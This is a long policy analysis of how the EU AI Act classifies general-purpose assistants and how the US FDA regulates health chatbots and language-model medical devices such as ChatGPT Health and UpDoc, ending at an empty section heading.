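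In July, the European Parliament and Council showed that legislators can write a rule that does not depend on intended purpose. Their amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system intended for this. It also may not sell one whose design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible, unless it has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it. A disclaimer would not be enough, because the safeguards have to work. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Act contains no similar ban on systems that readily help with weapons.

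### Objections to the Commission's reading

Lawyers who advise AI companies have mostly warned about the practical effect. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says paragraph 12 effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that it "may set a high bar" for providers who want to rebut that presumption. Many providers openly promote their assistants for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions. Slaughter and May, another law firm, suggests that providers may want to revisit their sales materials and terms of use.

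The software industry objects to the reading itself. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a submission from the Business Software Alliance, argues that the Commission's paragraphs on intended purpose, together with one that narrows the Article 6(3) exemption, "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category". GPAI is short for general-purpose AI. The Alliance makes three main points:

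- Contract terms and product documents are the normal way to limit how customers use software, so a provider that actively restricts high-risk uses in them should get credit for it.
- Providers may not be able to see or control what business customers do with a general-purpose system.
- Classification happens when a system goes on sale, and at that moment a general-purpose system has no high-risk use. The customer that later chooses one should be responsible.

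The Alliance's first point is a fair request for clarity, because the draft contains no worked example of a general-purpose assistant whose exclusions are good enough. But the Alliance exaggerates when it claims that the category would disappear, because an assistant with consistent exclusions remains a general-purpose system outside the high-risk class.

The visibility argument has some force for software that customers run on their own servers. It has less when the provider hosts the assistant and already enforces a usage policy against spam or fraud. The timing argument is the weakest, because the provider's sales material is complete on the day of sale, and the provider can know what it has told customers without predicting what they will do.

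A better legal objection is that paragraph 12 blurs the Act's definitions of intended purpose and misuse. Foreseeability belongs to the definition of misuse, yet the Commission uses it to help decide what the provider intended. A company that says "any task" may not have considered credit scoring. Article 25 also refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, so the Act's drafters evidently expected some to exist.

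On the other hand, the definition of intended purpose expressly includes promotional material, and "any task" ordinarily includes ranking job applicants. Article 75(2) of the Act covers the supervision of general-purpose systems that customers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. It would rarely apply if such systems were never high-risk until a customer changed them. The Commission's reading also stops a provider from profiting from sales to recruiters while leaving each recruiter to carry out a conformity assessment of software it did not build and cannot inspect.

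The reading seems sound where a provider promotes a listed use, and more open to challenge where the provider has only been vague. If the final guidelines keep it, its main effect may be that providers draft their exclusions more carefully, because meeting the high-risk requirements for hiring, grading and credit all at once would cost far more than rewriting a website. The provider would lose some sales to recruiters but keep almost complete control over the intended purpose, which determines its product's risk class.

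### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25 of the Act moves the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The third case expressly covers general-purpose systems.

Suppose an employer buys the version of the assistant with consistent exclusions and sets it up to rank applicants anyway. The employer has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment. If it had bought the version with no exclusions, recruitment would have been part of the intended purpose, and the employer would have been only a deployer. This is the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI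 system professionally. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and overseeing the results.

DLA Piper says that the user of a multi-purpose system, not its provider, defines the intended purpose. That does not match Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. But the result is much the same after a change of purpose, because the user has become the provider.

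An employer in this position will usually know very little about how the assistant works. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to cooperate. Under the July amendment by the European Parliament and Council, the provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. So the exclusions that keep the assistant out of the high-risk class can also free its provider from helping the employer. This can be defended as fair, since the employer ignored a clear warning, but it does little for the applicants, whose CVs are now in a system that nobody with inside knowledge has assessed for hiring.

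A software company that openly builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is in a better position. It is the provider from the start, and it must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

The outcome is less clear when a manager pastes a dozen CVs into the assistant one afternoon. BSA argues that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system changes its purpose, which would make the manager's employer a provider. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on providers' responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article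 25. Even with these guidelines, an authority would have trouble finding such cases, and many employers would not know they had become providers.

### Which assistants the AI Office supervises

National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, but amended Article 75 puts some assistants under the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model it runs on. This covers ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the assistant and its GPT models. A start-up's assistant that runs on another company's model normally stays with a national authority, even if subscribers could not tell it apart from ChatGPT.

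The AI Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model. The EU gives this status to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

Several exceptions apply where the Office's role depends on a shared developer. The broadest covers AI systems related to products regulated by the laws in Annex I. If a toy company trained its own model and put it in a talking doll, national authorities, which already deal with toys, would still supervise the doll's AI. The other exceptions cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves.

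These rules determine who supervises an assistant but don't affect whether it is high-risk. Under them, the AI Office would judge whether the exclusions published by a company such as OpenAI are consistent enough. The Office normally supervises only the provider, so a national authority would deal with an employer that used the assistant to rank applicants. If that authority suspected the provider of breaking the Act, it could ask the Office to investigate, and the Office would have four months to say whether it would act.

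### What remains if the assistant is not high-risk

An assistant outside the high-risk class must still comply with the Act's prohibitions and its transparency rules, which require the provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. The company that makes the underlying model has separate duties. Two general product laws may also apply.

Recital 166 of the EU's AI Act gives the General Product Safety Regulation the role of safety net for AI systems that are "related to products" and fall outside the high-risk class. The regulation protects consumers' health and safety, including their mental health, and requires manufacturers to analyse a product's risks before sale. It does not cover financial loss or unfair rejection for a job, and it does not apply to tools that only businesses are likely to use. It defines a product as an "item", which clearly includes a talking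 doll, but lawyers disagree about whether it includes an assistant that exists only on a website.

The other is the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and will apply to products that go on sale after that date. A person who suffers harm can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must normally show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

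The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Discrimination, breach of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves to support a claim. An applicant whom the assistant ranked last because of her age would need to rely on equality law.

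If a subscriber injured his lungs after following the assistant's advice on mixing cleaning products, the directive would cover that kind of harm. He might still face a dispute over whether the software was defective or the information was merely wrong, because information is not a product according to the directive's recitals.

The prospect of such claims may make providers more careful, but the directive does not require anyone to examine the assistant before it goes on sale. A court examines it only after someone has been harmed and brought a claim. Compensation can pay for one subscriber's medical treatment, but it would be a poor remedy for an attack that killed thousands of people, even if their families could prove that the assistant had helped the attacker.

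## Chatbots that give medical advice and the US definition of a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software usually counts as one only if its intended use is medical. Intended use is the closest American equivalent of the EU's "intended purpose", but the FDA can look beyond the seller's own statements to determine it. Every week, hundreds of millions of people ask health questions of chat assistants whose makers disclaim any medical purpose. Whether the FDA can regulate the answers depends on how broadly it interprets intended use.

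### What makes software a device

The definition comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a paper for the agency's advisory committee on digital health, reproduces it in full. A device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article that meets at least one of these descriptions:

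- Official US reference works on medicines recognise it.
- Its intended use is to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to prevent, treat, relieve or cure a disease.
- Its purpose is to affect the structure or any function of the body.

Products that work mainly through chemical action in the body, or that the body has to metabolise, are not devices. Arguments over whether software is a device are mostly about the part of the definition that mentions diagnosis and treatment.

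Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the law excluded software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data, as well as some software that helps doctors make decisions. These exclusions apply to functions, not whole products, so if an app suggests walks and also detects irregular heartbeats, only the heartbeat detection can count as a device.

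### How the FDA works out intended use

The most direct evidence of a product's intended use is what the company claims, and small differences in wording matter. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document on low-risk products, an app may track sleep, work and exercise and claim that this "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. The wellness policy would no longer cover the same app if it claimed to help treat an anxiety disorder.

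The FDA can also use as evidence the product's design, how it is distributed, and what the company knows about how customers actually use it, according to Quincy Martin and Alex Peile in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. Under the EU's AI Act, the evidence is mainly what the provider publishes. In principle, then, an American company has less control over its product's legal status than a European one.

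When firms such as 23andMe began selling genetic tests directly to consumers in the 2000s, some people argued that the tests were an information service outside the FDA's authority, but the FDA decided it could regulate them. In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* (2023), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, compared language models to those tests and said she considers the agency's authority rather broad.

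### What device status requires

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a company must do before sale:

- **Class I** is for low-risk devices. The company must register, list the device, report harmful incidents and run a quality system. These general duties apply to the other classes too.
- **Class II** is for moderate risk. The company usually has to submit a notification, known as a 510(k), and the FDA must find the device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance.
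- **Class III** is for high risk. The company needs the FDA's approval, which requires clinical evidence.

A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a separate route called de novo classification. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices containing AI by June 2026, most of them through the 510(k) process. None appeared to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. A company that wanted to sell a triage chatbot, which tells patients how urgently they need care, might therefore struggle to find an equivalent device and might need one of the more demanding routes.

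### The exemption for decision support

Some hospital software suggests diagnoses or treatments to doctors. The FDA calls this clinical decision support, and explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that such a function is not a device if it meets all four of the criteria that Congress set:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
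2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

For example, a single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream remains a device.

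The requirement for independent review is the hardest one for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that sellers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, and it wants the doctor to be able to see how the logic applied to the patient. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any recommendation, but the justification may not describe how the model arrived at the recommendation. A tool that cites the relevant passage of a clinical guideline would have a better chance of meeting the requirement, because the doctor could check the passage.

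Software that helps doctors make urgent decisions is not excluded from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's view is that a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning, and that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they must act quickly. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even though the alarm goes to a doctor.

The exemption does not cover advice to patients. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, such as an insulin-dose calculator for people with diabetes, meets the definition of a device. It also says it will follow its existing policies for such software. Under some of those policies, the FDA chooses not to regulate low-risk functions, so a patient-facing product can legally be a device and still go unregulated.

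Congress also let the health secretary override the exemption. After notice and a comment period, the secretary can bring a decision-support function back under device law by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This finding depends on the function's likely harm rather than its marketing, but the secretary has to make it separately for each function.

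#### What changed in January 2026

Critics complained that the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support added conditions with no basis in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026, without asking for comments first.

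The most significant change, according to Boubker (2026) in *Digital Health Policy*, concerns software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. The FDA still holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific treatment or diagnostic directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

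The FDA limits this leniency according to the software's inputs and the urgency of the decision. Software that uses blood pressure, weight, smoking status and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble can qualify. If it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device that the FDA intends to oversee. Because the FDA has only promised not to enforce the rules, it could reverse this policy without any change in the law. On 29 January it issued another version of the guidance, but only to correct leftover wording about time-critical decisions.

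### The general wellness policy

A product falls under the wellness policy if its only intended use is general wellness and its risk is low. Permitted claims cover topics such as weight, fitness, sleep, stress and concentration. A company can mention a chronic disease only to claim that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and the link between the lifestyle and the disease must be generally accepted in medicine.

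To decide whether a product is low-risk, the FDA asks whether it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone unless specific controls are applied. These criteria suit physical devices better than chatbots, which harm people by giving them wrong information. The FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, but if the seller makes no claims about disease, the agency does not treat the inaccuracy as a safety risk that needs special controls. The risk assessment of software that only supplies information therefore depends on the seller's claims.

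The FDA also revised this guidance on 6 January, mainly to deal with wearable sensors. According to Boubker, the agency's 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, a wearables company, had left the industry confused about what companies could claim. The new version allows a wristband to show blood pressure as a wellness feature if the company has validated the readings and does not imply a medical use.

A wellness product can now also tell its user that seeing a health professional may help when a reading falls outside the normal wellness range. It must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, or recommend a treatment. These limits apply to both the product's behavior and its advertising, and a chatbot that comments on watch data could easily exceed them. The FDA seems to have had simpler notifications in mind, and none of the nine worked examples in the guidance is a chatbot.

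### What ChatGPT Health does

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, a day after the FDA published the two revisions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it is a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask it to explain test results, prepare them for an appointment, suggest diets and exercise, or compare insurance plans. At launch, OpenAI offered it to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

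OpenAI says the product should support medical care, not replace it, and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It also says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. More than 260 physicians helped shape the answers, including "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician".

Several of these functions are easy to classify. Comparing insurance plans has no medical purpose, and suggesting exercise for general fitness fits the wellness policy. Explaining a test result is harder to classify, because an explanation can range from defining cholesterol to telling someone their results suggest liver disease. Judging whether symptoms need urgent care looks most like the patient-facing decision support that the FDA considers a device.

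### Whether ChatGPT Health is legally a device

Martin and Peile argue that OpenAI's new product is a medical device because one function with a diagnostic purpose is enough to bring it under the FDA's authority, whatever its other functions do. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and some will inevitably use the new product to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a mark on the skin. They argue that if OpenAI doesn't prevent this, the lack of safeguards is a deliberate design choice and shows that diagnosis is part of the intended use.

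The last step is the weakest, because a medical encyclopaedia does not stop its readers from diagnosing themselves either, and a rule based only on foreseeable use would also cover search engines. The Petrie-Flom Center piece could have given more weight to OpenAI's design and marketing choices, which are better evidence of a medical purpose than a missing safeguard. The company connected the assistant to medical records and worked with physicians on how urgently it should send people to a clinician. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* reported that the company's marketing showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms.

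The contrary argument is that a general tool does not acquire a medical purpose just because people ask it medical questions. Jesse Atkins, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules, told Bloomberg Law in 2023 that he could not see the FDA ever regulating ChatGPT itself, because it was not intended for medical use. He could imagine the agency regulating a similar product for clinicians if a company sold it for diagnosis or treatment. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, likewise notes that applications can escape device regulation if their makers did not design them for medical purposes.

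This argument is persuasive for the ordinary ChatGPT of 2023, which answered questions about rashes as well as questions about tax. It is weaker for a product with "Health" in its name that reads the user's blood tests. OpenAI can still reply that helping people understand their health is different from diagnosing them, and its disclaimer supports that reply. For symptom advice, the case for calling the product a device seems stronger, but a court could reasonably disagree.

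The FDA does not appear to have said publicly which side it takes. Its 2025 committee paper places generative AI products on a spectrum, from those that are not devices to those its oversight focuses on, but doesn't identify where a consumer health assistant belongs. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating generative AI devices. One response, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), urges the agency not to use "device" for tools outside the statutory definition. That is legally correct, but it doesn't settle which tools fall outside the definition.

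Martin and Peile also say that the FDA should be obliged to act, but the agency has wide discretion over which products to pursue. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent approach to some AI products as "somewhat deregulatory". A company in OpenAI's position therefore faces some legal uncertainty, but there has been little sign of enforcement so far.

### How well chatbots judge urgency

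The dispute would matter less if the advice were reliably good. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product within days of its launch. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient passed on a misleading comment, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious.

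ChatGPT Health gave 960 responses. In each one, it had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians had already agreed on the right answers.

In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. But those 64 responses involved only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

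In the asthma case, the chatbot identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. With ketoacidosis, it told every patient to go to the emergency department when given only their symptoms, but gave less urgent advice in 5 of 16 responses when it also had their laboratory results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar problem in a case of suicidal thoughts, in which a patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. Without test results, all 16 responses showed a banner with a crisis line. When the researchers added normal test results, none did. Extra medical data raised accuracy across all the clear cases from 55% to 78%, so connecting records can help. But these failures involve the feature that sets ChatGPT Health apart from ordinary ChatGPT, and a check before sale could have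 looked for them.

The format of the test may explain some of the errors, because a user would normally get a paragraph of advice rather than one of four categories. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reused the original 60 cases, rewrote them as a patient might write them, and tested the effect of requiring a single-letter answer. As its title indicates, it attributes part of the measured failure to the format. This is a fair criticism of the 52% figure, but it does not explain why the crisis banner disappeared.

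Later models have also been tested on similar tasks, with better but uneven results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 answers to respiratory questions from each of three assistants:

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference level of urgency | 77% | 71% | 63% |
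| Advice not urgent enough, all cases | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| Advice not urgent enough, high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |

These were general assistants answering different questions, so we can't use the table to measure how much ChatGPT Health has improved. But the table shows that the choice of assistant matters, since Grok gave advice that was not urgent enough in 11 of 50 high-risk cases and ChatGPT did so in 4.

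Users may not be able to tell when an answer is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot all the facts it needed in one message and asked it to rate its own confidence. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of an emergency 23 times and reported high confidence each time.

UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a model gave accurate advice on its own but did much worse when real users supplied the information. Some users gave incomplete details or misread the answer, and the model sometimes focused too narrowly on a single term. A laboratory test of the model alone would miss most of these problems.

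### The same reply under different claims

None of these results determines whether a chatbot is a device. A chatbot that never made a mistake could be one, and a chatbot that often missed emergencies might not be. Suppose a woman with asthma describes her symptoms and the software replies that she has a moderate flare-up and should see a doctor within two days. The reply's legal status depends largely on how the company sells the software:

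| What the company sells | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A general assistant for any task, with no health marketing | Probably not a device, unless the FDA relies on evidence beyond the company's claims |
| A health assistant that explains medical records and disclaims diagnosis | Disputed, as with ChatGPT Health |
| An app that tells people with asthma whether they need emergency care | A device, because it has a medical purpose and advises patients |
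| A tool that helps doctors plan long-term asthma treatment | Exempt if it meets the four criteria, but advice during an attack would be too urgent to qualify |
| A breathing coach that may help people live well with asthma | A wellness product if it keeps to coaching, but this reply would go beyond that |

If the woman needs to be in hospital, the reply is equally dangerous in every row where she reads it herself. There is still a case for treating the products differently, because people may trust an app more when a company sells it for emergencies, and a broad rule could discourage companies from letting general assistants give useful health information at all. That case weakens as general assistants gain access to medical records and tailor their answers to the user.

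Some researchers would prefer a test based on what the software does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues that language models that perform therapy-like functions should be regulated as medical devices. Such a test would make disclaimers less important, but the FDA would have to decide when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy. A general assistant might move from one to the other many times a day without its maker having planned for it.

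The present approach also gives companies an incentive not to advertise their work on medical safety. If a company tested its assistant on asthma attacks, fixed the errors and advertised the results, it would be making a medical claim, and its assistant would be more likely to count as a device. A competitor that made no such claim could leave the errors in place and have a better argument that its assistant was not a device.

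## How the FDA treats medical devices built on language models

UpDoc is a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients can type in their blood sugar readings or report them by talking to a software agent. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025 (K253281), but the company did not announce this until 25 June 2026. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company described UpDoc as the first medical device software to use large language models that deal directly with patients.

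People disagree about whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device, but nobody disputes that UpDoc is one, because its maker sells it for managing diabetes and patients need a prescription for it. UpDoc therefore shows what happens once a product built on a language model comes under device law.

### How UpDoc got its clearance

UpDoc used the 510(k) route, so it compared its app with a similar device already on sale, called the predicate, and did not have to prove from scratch that the app worked. The app could use different technology if it was still as safe and effective as the predicate.

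UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an app from a company called Hygieia that also calculates a patient's next insulin dose. The clearance letter from the FDA (2025) comes with a summary in which UpDoc compares the two:

| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Keypad | Keypad, chat or voice |
| Symptoms | Not part of the calculation | Can change the dose or lock the app |
| Limit on each dose change | Normally 20% | 20% unless the clinician sets another limit |
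| How often the dose can rise | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides |

UpDoc supported the comparison with software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but did no clinical testing for the submission. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* reports that the company's founders had earlier led a randomised trial at Stanford of voice-based AI for adjusting insulin. But the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable", so the clearance does not seem to have relied on that trial.

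This is little evidence for software that tells people how much insulin to inject, but relying on it is easier to defend because the dose calculation is so close to d-Nav's. A chatbot that calculated doses by its own method could not rely on the same comparison.

### What the language model does in UpDoc

In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, infers the app's design from the FDA's summary and one of UpDoc's patents. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation and turns the patient's words into structured data, and a separate clinical algorithm then calculates the dose using rules the clinician has set.

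Suppose a clinician starts a patient on 20 units of long-acting insulin and tells the software to add 2 units every three days while the average morning reading is above 130. The patient reports several readings of around 160. The language model records the numbers, and the algorithm raises the dose to 22 units. As long as the model recorded the readings correctly, the same readings would always produce the same dose, however the patient phrased them.

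UpDoc only records whether the patient has symptoms and does not interpret or diagnose them. If the clinician's plan covers a symptom, the app follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose. Otherwise, the app locks and directs the patient to seek medical attention.

The language model could still cause harm by recording what a patient says incorrectly. If a patient said "sixty" and the app recorded 160, it would miss the dangerously low reading and not tell the patient to eat something sweet. The limit on dose changes would reduce the danger from a wrong dose, but the patient would still get no warning. The FDA concluded from the usability studies that patients could operate the app safely, but its decision summary contains no error rate for spoken readings.

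The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc make specified changes without a new 510(k). For example, the company can add languages, insulin products and ways of entering data, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. None of the listed categories mentions replacing the language model. Under the general rule in the FDA's letter, a replacement would need a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

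### Why UpDoc was easy to overlook

The Congressional Research Service found no authorised device that appeared to use generative AI, but it had little chance of recognising UpDoc as one from the FDA's public documents. The decision summary never mentions AI or a language model, and refers only to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)". The FDA classifies the app as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation named after lung-function calculators.

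The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) defines a device as "GenAI-enabled" if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality. Someone could argue that UpDoc falls outside this definition because fixed rules set the dose and patients can enter their data by keypad, or that it meets the definition because conversation is one of the app's main functions.

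Even after UpDoc's announcement, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". At least one cleared device seems to contain a language model, but the statement would still be accurate if it meant that no language model makes a regulated medical decision.

### How the FDA came to write its discussion paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, to generative AI. In its paper for the meeting, the FDA noted that a product's output can make its intended use unclear. It gave the example of software that summarises a patient's appointment. If the software invents a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned, it has gone beyond summarising, even if its label lists only that use.

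Opinions differed on whether the FDA needed new methods. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, thought the agency's existing tools were sufficient. The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its review routes. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI.

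On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA's web page for the paper states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The page also leaves open whether the agency already has the legal powers for the approaches the paper discusses.

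Formal guidance may take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, approving the first change control plans in 2020. UpDoc's clearance could similarly serve as a precedent, at least for apps that keep the language model out of the medical decision.

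### Sorting functions by independence and consequences

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of a generative AI function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, which has four levels: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples, four of which fit into a simple grid:

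| | Less severe consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Information or advice | Using hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Deciding whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Action without supervision | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The FDA uses a cardiovascular risk score as its example of information that does not direct anyone to act. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin, which UpDoc gives, ranks high even though the patient decides whether to inject the insulin. But the FDA would assess functions, and it is unclear whether it would also rank UpDoc's language model high or treat it as a less risky way of collecting data.

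Wording matters less here than in deciding whether a product is a device. Under the FDA's proposal, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. Reviewers would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop, because a chat that starts with general information can end with instructions. They might rank functions for patients higher than similar ones for doctors, since patients are less able to check the output.

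These ideas apply only to devices. According to Covington, the FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in health care may fall outside the focus of its oversight, but does not specify which. A disclaimer might therefore keep a health assistant outside the grid, even though it could not move a device to a safer place on it. The discussion paper does not settle whether ChatGPT Health is a device.

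Covington also notes that the FDA does not explain how the grid relates to device Classes I to III, or how much evidence it would expect for each part. A company could therefore place its product on the grid and still not know whether it needs a clinical trial.

### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question patients might ask. Medical schools have a similar problem with trainees, so they examine them on a range of cases and then supervise them in practice. The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" that borrows from this method.

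The first stage is benchmarking, a large set of tests that do not involve patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the FDA would choose according to the device's intended use and risk:

- Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope, and expressing uncertainty when the evidence is unclear.
- Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and communication.
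- Two concern whether performance holds up when users phrase things differently, and across groups of patients, including people with different accents.
- One concerns AI agents.

A device would fail the safety tests if it sent every patient to the emergency department or if it reassured people who needed urgent care. Examiners would test whether it stays within its scope by trying to trick it with hidden instructions, emotional pressure or a long conversation that gradually changes the subject. They would also mark it down for refusing legitimate requests.

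These tests could have revealed some of the problems that researchers found in ChatGPT Health after its launch, such as the disappearing crisis-line banner. But OpenAI would not have to run them unless the FDA treated the product as a device and adopted this testing approach.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that companies would set their methods, scoring rules and pass marks before testing. The people scoring the answers would have to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of its model. According to Innolitics, the FDA would apply the same condition to a language model used as a judge. That seems sensible, because a judge built on the device's own model might share the device's mistakes and so miss them.

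Good benchmark scores may not carry over to real patients, so the FDA describes a second stage, clinical confirmation. A company could test the device on past cases, or on current cases without showing staff its answers. It could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, or run a prospective study, which follows new patients. The FDA does not expect a prospective study for every device.

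When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice could matter a great deal because a device that matches the median clinician might still make errors that a panel would catch, and one device can repeat an error across thousands of patients.

Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, as Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports. States license doctors, and the FDA regulates their tools. Software that examines a patient and prescribes a drug would not fit neatly into either category.

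### Replacing some evidence with monitoring

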